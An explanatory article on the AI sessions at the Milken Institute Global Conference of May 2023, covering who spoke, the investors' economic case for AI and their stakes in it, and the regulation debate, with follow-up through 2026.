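# Generative AI at the Milken Institute Global Conference, May 2023

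## What was the 2023 Global Conference, and how much of it was about AI?

The Milken Institute Global Conference is an annual spring meeting of investors, company executives and public officials in Beverly Hills, California. The Milken Institute, a nonprofit think tank founded by the financier Michael Milken, hosts it. Milken made his fortune in the 1980s from junk bonds and leveraged buyouts, pleaded guilty in 1990 to securities fraud and tax violations, and received a pardon from President Donald Trump in 2020, according to Fortune's preview of the 2023 meeting, *Global elite heads to Milken conference in California*.

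The 2023 Global Conference, the 26th, ran from 30 April to 3 May at the Beverly Hilton hotel, under the theme "Advancing a Thriving World". On opening day, the Milken Institute (2023) said it expected 3,500 attendees and more than 900 speakers. Fortune reported more than 280 sessions. The cheapest ticket came with an annual membership package that started at $25,000, though some attendees got discounts. People often call the event "Davos West", after the World Economic Forum's gathering in the Swiss Alps, and it draws a similar audience of bankers, fund managers, chief executives and politicians.

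The institute streamed the more than 150 public sessions online. Up to 130 or so other entries were not streamed, including invite-only roundtables, private meals, yoga classes and three rounds of "Puppy Playtime". Two of the more interesting AI entries were also closed, so the streams give only a partial view of what attendees thought of AI.

### AI in the spring of 2023

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Most of the excitement in 2023 was about large language models. Engineers train such a model on a very large amount of text by having it repeatedly predict what comes next and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. When a user asks a question, the model produces a likely next fragment of text, adds it to what is already there, and repeats. This basic procedure doesn't check the result against the facts, so the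 model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. A falsehood that a model presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination". Conference speakers also talk a lot about "guardrails", a loose word for any limit on AI, whether from a law, an agreement among companies or the design of the product.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022, and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 1 May, the first full day of panels in Beverly Hills, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies all of these systems, had left Google so that he could speak freely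 about the dangers of AI.

The Milken Institute (2023) announced its first agenda on 10 April. The announcement listed eleven topics, with AI between cybersecurity and corporate philanthropy. It also named nine sessions, none of which had AI in the title. It did not mention Arati Prabhakar, who advised the president on technology as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The opening-day release lists her among the recent additions.

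### Counting the sessions

The full programme from the Milken Institute (2023) has a title for every session and, for most of the panels, a description and a list of speakers. The words "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appear in four titles:

- "Head in the Clouds: Embracing the Potential and Promise of Artificial Intelligence"
- "New Frontiers: What Artificial Intelligence Means for the Future", which was invite-only
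- "Governing AI: Ethics, Regulation, and Practical Applications"
- "How Do Drugs Get Approved Faster Using RWE and AI?"

The last of these is barely about AI. Its description mentions AI and RWE together in the first sentence, and the rest is entirely about RWE (real-world evidence, meaning data from ordinary medical care rather than clinical trials).

Six more sessions mention AI only in their descriptions. The panel on the future of work was to discuss how technologies like AI would change hiring, training and retention. One on digital transformation gave AI as its example of a disruptive technology, and one on biotech raised the possibility that enthusiasm for AI had drawn investors away from the sector. The other three list AI alongside other topics: cloud computing and blockchain for a panel on financial infrastructure; gaming, art and education for one on immersive media; and the metaverse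 and the influencer economy for one on streaming. Grouping AI with the metaverse looks odd now but was fairly normal for a business conference in early 2023.

Four of the more than 280 sessions, or about one in 70, referred to AI in their titles. Including descriptions raises the count to ten, or about one in 28. Both counts are minimums, because the archived programme text breaks off on Wednesday afternoon, partway through the streaming panel's entry. Cryptocurrency and other digital assets also appeared in four titles, half a year after the exchange FTX collapsed.

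A keyword count misses some sessions that could clearly have covered AI. The conversation with Prabhakar had no description, but it was the first half of a two-part session called "Transformational Technology", with "Head in the Clouds" as the second half. "Tech Titans" featured the investor Reid Hoffman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who were both heavily involved in AI by then, but its description refers only to "the future of technology" and doesn't mention AI. The table therefore includes these two sessions, along with a closed Sunday event where the only listed speaker from OpenAI appeared.

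| Session | Day | Access | Moderator | Listed speakers | AI in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Matters Now | Sunday 30 April | Invite-only | Niall Ferguson, Connie Loizos, Michael Milken, Gillian Tett, Daniel Yergin | Brad Lightcap (OpenAI) and eight others | No |
| A Conversation with White House OSTP Director Dr. Arati Prabhakar | Monday 1 May | Public | Julia Boorstin (CNBC) | Arati Prabhakar | No |
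| Head in the Clouds | Monday 1 May | Public | Julia Boorstin (CNBC) | Elad Gil (investor), Ashton Kutcher (Sound Ventures), Peter Lee (WorldQuant Predictive), Nicola Mendelsohn (Meta), Alexandr Wang (Scale AI) | Title |
| New Frontiers | Monday 1 May | Invite-only | David Steinberg (Zeta Global) | None | Title |
| Governing AI | Tuesday 2 May | Public | Gadi Schwartz (NBC News) | Paula Goldman (Salesforce), Paul Kedrosky (SK Ventures), Kai-Fu Lee (Sinovation Ventures), John Quinn (Quinn Emanuel) | Title |
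| How Do Drugs Get Approved Faster Using RWE and AI? | Tuesday 2 May | Public | William K. Oh (Prostate Cancer Foundation) | Paul Boutros (UCLA), Mei Sheng Duh (Analysis Group), Jack Hidary (Sandbox AQ), Susan Winckler (Reagan-Udall Foundation) | Title |
| Tech Titans | Tuesday 2 May | Public | Stephanie Ruhle (MSNBC) | Reid Hoffman (Greylock), Eric Schmidt (Schmidt Futures) | No |

None of these sessions was long. The Milken Institute's *Part 2* (2023) page lists "Head in the Clouds" as a forty-minute session before lunch on Monday, with five speakers and a moderator. Hoffman and Schmidt also had forty minutes, according to the Institute's *Tech Titans* (2023) page.

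The hour-long session "New Frontiers" fits the subject most closely. In the programme as archived, the phrase "generative AI" appears only in its description. The Milken Institute's *New Frontiers* (2023) page describes a discussion among "leaders across this industry" on the ethics of generative AI, including data privacy, bias and disinformation. It lists only the moderator, David Steinberg, who ran the marketing-technology company Zeta Global, so the other participants can't be identified from it. The session was closed but, unlike several other closed sessions, was not labelled off the record, though this made little practical difference to outsiders.

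### Who was there and who was not

The institute billed the "Head in the Clouds" speakers as "leading practitioners and developers of the next generation of artificial intelligence", which was a generous description. Gil and the actor Kutcher were there as venture investors. Mendelsohn ran Meta's dealings with advertisers and other business customers, and had no role in its AI research. Wang's company, Scale AI, prepared training data for the firms that build large models. Peter Lee was the chairman of WorldQuant Predictive, a prediction-software company with ties to the investment firm WorldQuant. He is not the Peter Lee who heads Microsoft Research and had just co-written a book about GPT-4 in medicine.

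None of the AI panels included the head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the three laboratories generally thought to be leading the field at the time. OpenAI did send its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, but the programme lists him only in "What Matters Now", an invite-only series of informal conversations on the opening Sunday. The public AI sessions therefore had no listed speaker from OpenAI, the company that had prompted most of them. Other guests listed for the invite-only series included the head of the International Monetary Fund, the chief executive of ExxonMobil and Senator Joe Manchin. The programme does not give topics or match guests to moderators, so the subject of Lightcap's conversation can only be guessed.

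The statement that no laboratory heads came needs qualifying, because two speakers had technical and commercial stakes in AI that their listed titles understate, though neither ran one of the three leading laboratories. The institute listed Hoffman as a partner at the venture firm Greylock and co-founder of LinkedIn, but he had also co-founded Inflection, a start-up that trained its own large models. Newcomer introduced him as Inflection's co-founder in *Two Titans on the Future of AI*, a podcast episode recorded at a later conference. Kai-Fu Lee, who spoke on the "Governing AI" panel, was listed as chairman of his investment firm. He had worked in AI research, development and investment for more than three decades, according to the Milken Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee* page, and had run Google's business in China. By February 2024 he was also leading the effort to build 01.AI, a new company working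 on large language models, according to the Economic Club of New York's *Kai-Fu Lee* (2024) page.

The absence of AI safety researchers is clearer. None of the speakers on the AI panels worked mainly on the technical problem of keeping advanced systems under human control, which was largely the concern behind the March open letter and Hinton's resignation. The closest was Paula Goldman, who worked on the ethical use of Salesforce's products. The Stanford political scientist Rob Reich and the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, who had leaked the company's internal research, spoke on Wednesday on a panel about the digital age and democracy, but AI does not appear in its description.

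The "Governing AI" panel also had nobody from government. Its members were two investors, a Salesforce executive and a trial lawyer, although the description on the Milken Institute's *Governing AI* (2023) page raises the possibility of the public and private sectors agreeing on "rules of the road". Prabhakar was the only official with a slot in the AI part of the programme, and she spoke on Monday in a separate conversation.

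### Before and after

AI was on the conference's agenda before ChatGPT. According to the Milken Institute's *Part 1* (2022) page, a one-hour session on 2 May 2022 opened with Schmidt on the evolution and ethics of AI, followed by a panel on its use in business. The 2023 programme kept roughly that mixture of investment and ethics, with more sessions.

Later conferences continued in the same direction. The 2024 conference had sessions on the economics of AI, listed on the Milken Institute's *The Rising AI Economy* (2024) page, and on who should regulate it. Worth's *Shaping a Shared Future* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was on stage for the discussion of regulation. The 2025 sessions included "AI Leadership: Business Aspirations and Value Propositions" and "The AI Rollout: Revolution, Regulation, and Repercussions". But the Milken Institute's announcement of that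 year's agenda, *World Leaders Join Prominent Experts in Business, Health, and Philanthropy* (2025), still put AI well down a list of topics, after climate change.

The big change came in 2026, when at least ten session titles contained "AI", according to the agenda in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Milken 2026 Global Conference* (2026) and the institute's own pages. The event had not grown enough to explain this, since the Milken Institute's *Highlights* (2026) counts 298 public and private sessions, compared with 280-odd in 2023. Conrad Kiechel, who ran the institute's programming in both years, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that AI would be the key discussion, and Jewish Insider (2026) called it "the buzzword at Milken, just like it is everywhere else right now". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a session to himself. Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of the technology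 industry, sat on a panel about AI and humanity, where the discussion turned to mass unemployment.

On this evidence, 2023 was an early step in a steady build-up, well short of the peak. The speaker list and online viewing changed less than the session titles did. The Milken Institute's list of notable speakers for 2026 still has no head of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The most-watched session online was "Global Capital Markets", and the highest-ranked session with AI in its title came ninth.

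## What economic case did investors and executives make for AI?

The main public session on what AI would do for business was "Head in the Clouds", on the Monday of the conference. In its description of the session, the Milken Institute asked how AI would change social, political and economic life, and whether developers could make it complement human intelligence. The five speakers had forty minutes between them to answer.

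News reports of the panel quote Ashton Kutcher at length, and Alexandr Wang and Elad Gil more briefly, but don't quote Peter Lee or Nicola Mendelsohn. Mendelsohn's omission is unfortunate because Meta was the only very large, established business represented, and she could have said what AI was doing for its advertisers.

### Kutcher's argument

Kutcher's case started from the idea that people control AI and use it for their own ends. He said AI was turning out to be a tool, though many had thought of it as a "foreign object that acts upon you", according to Fox News' *Ashton Kutcher reveals why he's betting on Artificial Intelligence*.

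He then argued that this tool would give more people access to expensive services. In his most developed example, education, he said language models can break a difficult concept into easier pieces, so students around the world could have an "always-on tutor" (Benzinga, *Ashton Kutcher Says Companies Not Investing In AI Will Go Out Of*). He expected medicine and law to become similarly personalised, and thought people who couldn't afford a lawyer would get cheaper legal help. He called AI an "equity and inclusion play that is massive" ("play" is investors' slang for a bet).

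Legal advice is expensive because it takes a lawyer's time, while a trained model can answer one more routine question at very little cost. Clients gain from the lower price, but lawyers may lose from it. Kutcher called the effect on professionals "a reinvention of skilled labor markets", which is consistent with both outcomes.

The weak point in Kutcher's argument is AI's reliability. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. As professionals, they could have looked the cases up. A tenant with an eviction notice, the person Kutcher's argument was about, is less likely to catch such an error.

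Kutcher gave companies a much harsher warning, saying that one "sleeping on this" was "probably going to be out of business". Benzinga and Silverman (2023), in *Ashton Kutcher Warns Companies to Embrace AI*, both relied on Business Insider for their account, and the only reason either gives for the warning is that the technology was so good and so powerful to use.

A company that waits a year to adopt AI won't necessarily fail. If anyone can use the tool, the company can start then, probably with a cheaper and better version. Waiting would put it out of business only if early users gained something latecomers couldn't quickly copy, such as better data or customers who don't come back. This may well be true in some industries. Eric Schmidt thought early adopters would gain an advantage, but a company can survive at a disadvantage for a long time.

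### The race with China

Wang and Gil based their case more on national power than on profits. According to Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to humanity?*, Wang compared the moment to the Second World War, when the countries that most quickly adopted new technology for combat and intelligence won. He wanted AI companies to approach the federal government and offer their technology for defence. Gil also spoke of a race, and he worried mainly that new regulation would slow the United States down.

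Kutcher agreed about the race but thought China had a handicap. He argued that the Chinese government can't tolerate a model whose output it can't predict, because the output might contradict the Communist Party. Developers would have to adjust their models to prevent this, which could make the models worse. His argument has some basis, since a language model composes each answer afresh and nobody can approve them all in advance. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since released strong models under those rules, so the handicap looks smaller than he suggested.

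The panellists disagreed about which country was winning. Wang said China "is ahead", while Kutcher said of the United States, "Right now we have an advantage". Wang was speaking about national security and may have meant military use, in which case both statements could be true. Both men concluded that the right response was to go faster.

### What the speakers stood to gain

Kutcher had an unusually direct interest in AI. On the day of the panel, his venture capital firm, Sound Ventures, announced that it had closed a $240 million AI fund, as Fox News reported. *Ashton Kutcher raised a $243 million investment fund in just five weeks* (Ludlow, 2023) gives the slightly higher figure and lists holdings in OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI, which makes image-generating models. A five-week fundraising period would have started in late March, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4. The fund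 made up about a quarter of the roughly $1 billion the firm managed.

Investors offered Ashton Kutcher's AI fund more money than it would take, according to *Ashton Kutcher has launched an oversubscribed A.I. investment fund worth $240 million* (Pringle, 2023). Effie Epstein, Kutcher's partner at Sound Ventures, called the holdings an "ecosystem bet". The firm expected a winner to emerge and wanted to own part of every likely candidate. Kutcher compared the situation to early web search, when a dozen or more companies competed, and thought one, two or perhaps three models would end up everywhere.

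When Kutcher told a room full of executives and investors that companies ignoring AI would probably fail, he was urging them to buy a product from companies he partly owned. He was more measured in an interview with Bloomberg three days later, when he acknowledged that technology investing goes through cycles of hype, most recently over cryptocurrency, where his firm had also invested. He also said AI regulation was "needed badly", having warned on Monday against hamstringing AI companies "too deeply". The two statements are compatible if he wanted light rules soon, but his emphasis had changed.

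Wang stood to gain just as directly from his argument, since more military spending on AI would have been good for Scale AI. His biography on the Milken Institute's site, where speakers write their own, values the company at more than $7 billion and lists the US Department of Defense and OpenAI among its customers. Scale was worth nearly $14 billion by May 2025, according to CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The following month, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for just under half of the company and hired Wang.

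Fortune (2023) reported that Mendelsohn oversaw much of Meta's $114 billion in annual advertising revenue, and that she took on the role amid three consecutive quarters of falling revenue and at least 21,000 layoffs. Meta was looking to AI for help, and by April Mark Zuckerberg and two other top executives were spending most of their time on it, according to Pringle (2023). Gil's start-ups and Lee's prediction business would also have gained from wider enthusiasm for AI.

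None of this makes their claims wrong. People tend to invest in technologies they expect to succeed, and Kutcher's fund is at least evidence that he believed what he said. The problem was that the panel included nobody who had bought AI for an ordinary business and could report that it had gone badly.

### AI and jobs

Two other panels that Monday touched on AI at work, including "The Future of Work: Charting a New Course". Its description on the Milken Institute's site included a question about hiring and training, and another about how executives and employees could respect "the dignity of work" while "maximizing profit". The description did not mention that these two goals might conflict.

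Ambereen Toubassy, the chief financial officer of the workplace-software company Airtable, expected AI to take over routine tasks and leave people with more interesting work, according to *Milken Global Institute*, Airtable's write-up of her remarks. She said AI would eliminate some jobs but would mostly complement what people do.

Toubassy's main example came from Airtable's human resources department. An employee had written descriptions of each career level for one type of job, from novice upwards. He gave them to an AI system and asked for equivalent descriptions for the company's other functions. The system produced them in 20 minutes, and Toubassy said the work would otherwise have taken him weeks. She hoped human resources staff could use the saved time to train colleagues in person. A company could instead decide it needed fewer of these staff, and the example doesn't show which outcome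 is more likely.

Toubassy also said that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. The figure seems to come from the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The finding is good evidence that economies create new kinds of work, but it covers nearly eighty years, and a person who loses a job at fifty can't wait that long for new occupations to appear.

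Airtable's write-up covers only Toubassy. The panel also included Igor Tulchinsky, the founder of WorldQuant, and the head of the supermarket chain Kroger, whose view of AI and shop work would have been useful. The panels were also linked by an investment, since Kutcher's funds had backed Airtable, according to the Milken Institute's *Ashton Kutcher* page.

The other panel, on digital transformation, brought together the heads of Motorola Solutions, the accounting firm EY and three other companies. The Milken Institute (2023) listed questions about how leaders were coping with disruption and using it to rethink their businesses, none of which mentioned jobs.

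### How the claims have held up

Kutcher conflated two claims, that AI will matter to every company and that companies that wait will fail. At a technology conference in 2024, he made only the first, milder claim, saying that every company in the world would use AI in some way, according to Digital Watch's *Ashton Kutcher sees AI shaping every business* (2024).

The milder claim has held up well. Businesses took up AI quickly, at least in the sense of trying it. Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in 2025 that more than 80% of organisations had explored or piloted general tools such as ChatGPT and that nearly 40% had deployed them. The report became famous for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return on their spending on generative AI. That figure came from a fairly small set of interviews and survey answers, and "no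 return" meant no measurable effect on profit, which is a strict test for a new tool.

That figure came up at another of the institute's events. In a panel transcript from the Milken Institute (2025), the moderator John Quinn, the trial lawyer from the 2023 "Governing AI" panel, asked about "a drumbeat of negative comment" from business. Rodrigo Kede Lima, who ran Microsoft's business in Asia, replied that AI was at the stage the internet had reached in the mid-1990s, and that advisory firms were reporting better results than MIT had. Advisory firms sell help with AI, and Microsoft sells AI, so neither is neutral. The comparison with the 1990s is reasonable, but it also counts against Kutcher's warning, because plenty of companies that ignored the web in 1995 had time to catch up.

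Epstein, Kutcher's partner, said in May 2023 that businesses would take longer than consumers to adopt AI, but that chief executives needed to pay attention to it, according to Fox Business' *Business leaders 'can't afford not to pay attention' to AI*. If most early adopters had made little extra profit by 2025, a company that had waited until then had probably not fallen far behind.

The best example for the harsher claim came in the week of the conference. Pringle reported that shares in Chegg, an online education company, fell 49% after it admitted that students were using free chatbots for homework instead of paying for its study tools. Chegg had announced a study assistant built on GPT-4 two weeks earlier. But ChatGPT, which was more or less Kutcher's always-on tutor, offered a free alternative to much of what Chegg sold, and adopting AI sooner would not have changed that.

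For companies that merely use AI in their work, the early gains were modest. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in occupations where chatbots should be useful, and matched their answers to official records. Users reported saving around 3% of their working time. If pay makes up half of a company's costs, a rival that turned all of that time into lower pay costs would cut its total costs by 1.5%. That is a useful saving, but few companies would go out of business for lack of it. Later models can do far more work without help, so the gap between users and non-users may be wider now.

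Humlum and Vestergaard also found essentially no effect on pay or hours, which fits Toubassy's optimism. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Both findings could be right, since a company can leave its existing staff alone and hire fewer beginners. Neither Toubassy's example nor Kutcher's talk of opportunity dealt with people who had not yet been hired.

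The institute's language about jobs became much more pessimistic. In its description of a 2025 session, *Upskill Battle* (2025), the Milken Institute wrote that AI was "already displacing entire sectors of American workers". On its *Global Conference 2026* (2026) page for a session on work, it treated large changes as certain and asked whether institutions could keep up. These descriptions were written to advertise panels, so they are better evidence of what worried the organisers than of how many people had lost their jobs.

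The speakers were less certain. At the 2026 session, the moderator, Gadi Schwartz, asked whether the talk of disruption was "AI washed", meaning that companies were crediting AI with changes it had little to do with. The Brazilian entrepreneur Tallis Gomes answered that many companies claiming to disrupt everything with AI were only "a wrap of something", apparently a thin layer over someone else's technology, though he thought a few were genuine (Milken Institute, 2026).

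## What did speakers say about AI's risks and who should regulate it?

Arati Prabhakar, a White House official, spoke for twenty minutes on Monday 1 May and argued that the government had to deal with AI's risks. In the session immediately afterward, "Head in the Clouds", investors argued that it shouldn't hurry.

### Prabhakar and the White House

Prabhakar called AI "the most powerful technology of our time" and said people would use it for good and for ill, as they have other powerful technologies. Her main point was that "to seize its benefits we have to start by managing its risks", according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Wang and Gil prioritized speed instead.

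Prabhakar also said regulation was "a very active area" that took up a lot of her time. The administration had published fairly little, and none of it was binding. Her example was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP issued in October 2022. Under its five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should also know when such a system is making decisions about them and be able to reach a human who can correct its mistakes. Despite its name, the Blueprint created no legal rights, which Prabhakar more or less acknowledged when she spoke of turning its ideas "into practical policies".

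Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists three topics: making AI systems more transparent, testing whether they are safe and work properly, and protecting them from attackers. Officials told the companies to follow the Blueprint and a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both voluntary. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had separately agreed to a public evaluation of their systems. It took place in August at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where attendees tried to make the models misbehave.

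In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. President Joe Biden introduced binding rules on 30 October, when he signed an executive order on AI. Its strictest part required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. No publicly known model had reached it, so the requirement probably didn't apply to any company at first.

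An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can cancel it without asking Congress. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the most important piece of the policy Prabhakar had promised lasted less than fifteen months. On 23 January, Trump told officials to find and undo anything done under the order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, which was close to what Gil had argued in Beverly Hills.

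A law would have been harder to undo. According to the Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest*, Senator Michael Bennet proposed a federal agency for AI and other digital services in May 2023, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a plan for a broad AI bill in June. The Congress then in session enacted neither proposal.

### Schmidt's guardrails

Gil complained on Monday that the debate over AI rules was "incredibly one-sided" and that he hadn't heard anyone argue against regulation, Fox News reported. Eric Schmidt sounded like Prabhakar on AI's dangers but more like Gil on government.

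Schmidt's main appearance was the "Tech Titans" conversation with Reid Hoffman on Tuesday. The Milken Institute's description of the session included no question about risk or regulation. No transcript seems to have been published, and the press accounts of his views that week come from an interview he gave Yahoo Finance at the conference on Wednesday.

In that interview Schmidt warned that people might use AI to spread misinformation in democracies, develop new biological weapons and launch cyberattacks. He wanted guardrails against these uses and said that "we have to have this conversation now", according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI* (2023). All three are cases of misuse, where the AI carries out a user's harmful intentions. At a Carnegie Endowment event he illustrated the misinformation risk with a podcast in which AI tools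 had faked an interview between the broadcaster Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs, who died in 2011 (TechTarget's *Former Google CEO outlines dangers of generative AI*).

Schmidt also worried about ordinary errors. He compared ChatGPT to a student with an A in English and "a C or a D in facts", though he thought such limitations would probably disappear within a decade. He expected AI to change business more slowly than Kutcher did. He thought early adopters would have an advantage, but he saw "enormous hype" and said new technologies usually take about ten years to transform anything.

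He didn't want safeguards to let Europe or China overtake the United States, which in his view had invented the technology and should fix its shortcomings while using it. It is unclear from the reported parts of the interview who would write the rules, since "guardrails" can mean either a company's own policy or an act of Congress.

Schmidt was clearer in mid-May on NBC's *Meet the Press*. He said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" because nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible, according to Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*. He argued that early government rules tend to be too restrictive, and he preferred an agreement among the main companies to avoid "a race to the bottom" (Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to*). But he said the government could build a regulatory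 structure around the industry's rules once the industry had them roughly right.

Few officials in 2023 had trained a large model, and a badly written rule could have banned something harmless or missed the actual danger. But regulators in other fields manage despite the same lack of expertise. A drug company knows far more about its new drug than the Food and Drug Administration does, so the agency makes the company run trials and then judges the results. Governments can also bring in experts, as the United States had done with Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 final report, the commission recommended a "modest down payment" of $40 billion on AI.

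His alternative would also be hard to enforce. If several companies agree to hold back a risky product, each can gain by releasing it while the others wait, and companies that never signed can release it anyway. A voluntary agreement may still be better than nothing, particularly if it comes quickly, but it is least likely to hold under intense competition, which is when a race to the bottom would happen.

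### The replies to Schmidt

Futurism accused Schmidt of "still thinking like a tech CEO", but several technology chief executives were asking for government regulation. On 16 May, two days after the NBC broadcast, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the country needed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the idea a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also asked for government regulation, Android Authority reported.

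These requests were also self-interested, because a licence costs money and takes time to get, which matters less to Microsoft than to a start-up. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing at a closed Senate forum in September, according to attendees who spoke to Fortune (2023). So the industry had no common position on the rules Schmidt wanted it to write.

Schmidt doubted that the United States would create a new AI regulator, and it has not done so. At another event that year, he called the solutions "a broader question for society".

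### Hoffman's view

The coverage of "Tech Titans" doesn't report what Hoffman said, so this account of his position draws on other events that year. He was more relaxed than Schmidt about the technology. In September he told the CogX Festival that the six-month pause proposed in March was "foolishness" because an open letter would not make everyone stop. If anything, he wanted faster development so that AI could help with large social problems, and he agreed with the label "accelerationist" (Fortune (2023)).

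He still supported regulation in October, when he and Mustafa Suleyman, his co-founder at Inflection, urged the government to regulate powerful AI while accepting that the rules might not work, according to Axios' *Inflection AI founders on Trump, Twitter and Pi* (2023). The two positions are reasonably compatible, since a government can require safety tests without halting research. Inflection was also one of the seven companies that had made promises to the White House in July, and a pause on training would have hurt it directly.

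### The "Governing AI" panel

The session closest to the subject took place the same Tuesday. The Milken Institute asked the panel about the "rules of the road", what practical uses of AI would meet society's needs, and how organisations were building ethics into their work.

Only Kai-Fu Lee's answer appears in the institute's later account. He said he was "very much pro-regulation" and that "the dangers of not regulating are very serious". He thought it might take regulation to pressure "the large technology owners" to fix the problems (Milken Institute).

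This directly answers Schmidt's argument, though Lee said it nearly two weeks earlier. Schmidt thought the companies should go first because they understood the technology. Lee's point was that a company can know exactly what is wrong with its product and still have no strong reason to spend money on fixing it. Hallucinations are a fair example, since every developer knew about them and the companies sold the products anyway. Lee's wording also put the burden on the biggest companies, which would have suited him as an investor in smaller ones.

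There appears to be no published record of what Paula Goldman, Paul Kedrosky or John Quinn said at the conference, but Kedrosky and Quinn left some evidence of their views elsewhere. Kedrosky, one of the harshest early critics of ChatGPT, called in December 2022 for OpenAI to withdraw it until it could return under tight restrictions. If he repeated this at the conference, it was probably the strongest demand anyone made there. Quinn published an article in Newsweek in June about what his firm called "the battle between regulation and economic development" (Quinn Emanuel's *John B. Quinn Featured by Newsweek* (2023)), which at least shows that he saw a conflict between the two.

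The institute's digest overstates how much industry leaders at the conference agreed on regulation. It presents Lee's remark as typical and describes them as broadly sharing the Senate witnesses' view that AI needed regulation. But Gil had called new regulation premature at the conference a day earlier, and Kutcher had warned against holding American companies back.

### Was Europe "doing almost nothing"?

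In the Yahoo Finance interview, Schmidt said Europe was "doing almost nothing in this space", but he then mentioned a European law requiring AI systems to explain themselves when people use them for something critical.

He may have been thinking of the AI Act, a draft law that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and the European Parliament was still debating. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It would ban a few uses, set requirements on data quality, transparency and human involvement for high-risk uses such as medical devices, and apply much lighter rules to entertainment. The Commission wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots fit the scheme badly because the same product can write a joke or advise on a medical dose. Legislators therefore added requirements for general-purpose models. Two parliamentary committees voted for a version of these on 11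 May, eight days after Schmidt's interview.

Europe was also already using older law. At the end of March, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned on 28 April, two days before the conference opened, after OpenAI added privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data. No American regulator had taken comparable action.

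Schmidt's remark seems to have been about regulating AI as well as building it, because his next sentence was about a law. It would have been fairer if he had meant only building AI, since Europe had no competitor to OpenAI at the time and France's Mistral was only a few weeks old.

His point about explanations was stronger. A language model's answer comes from calculations over billions of numbers, and at the time nobody could trace the reasons for a particular answer well enough to satisfy a court. "Nor could your teenager", he added, which is true, but teenagers don't make decisions such as approving mortgages.

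The claim looks much worse now. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, though it warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the requirements with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At a 2024 conference in Aspen, a speaker listed many European digital laws and described the United States as "hot on the trail", citing Biden's order (Technology Policy Institute's *How Should we Regulate the Digital World* (2025)). Trump cancelled that order a few months later.

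China was already regulating AI when Gil and Kutcher warned that early rules would help it. It had rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), and in April it had published draft rules for generative AI that went further than anything in Washington. The Milken Institute noted that the draft protected privacy and intellectual property and also required AI output to reflect "core socialist values". Censorship of that kind could well slow a developer down, as Kutcher argued. But because the country they feared had regulated first, the panel needed to give more support for its worry that American rules would lose the race.

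### Elected officials

Prabhakar was an appointee, and the published accounts of the conference contain almost nothing on AI from elected politicians. Worth (2023) named California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among the notable speakers, but its paragraph on AI quotes only Kutcher and Prabhakar. No remarks on AI have turned up from Patrick McHenry or Maxine Waters, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. They also had a bank failure to deal with, since federal regulators had seized First Republic Bank early on Monday morning.

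Newsom's silence, if he was silent, is the most interesting in hindsight because, with no federal law in place, his opinion came to matter more than that of most people in Washington. In September 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

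### Loss of control

Speakers and organisers mostly raised the risks of people misusing AI or companies building it carelessly. Prabhakar spoke about safety, civil rights and privacy. Schmidt covered misinformation, weapons and cyberattacks, and the description of the closed session on ethics also listed bias. In the published remarks, no one discussed the possibility of people losing control of an AI system that pursues its own goals. Kutcher came closest when he dismissed the idea of AI as something that acts upon people.

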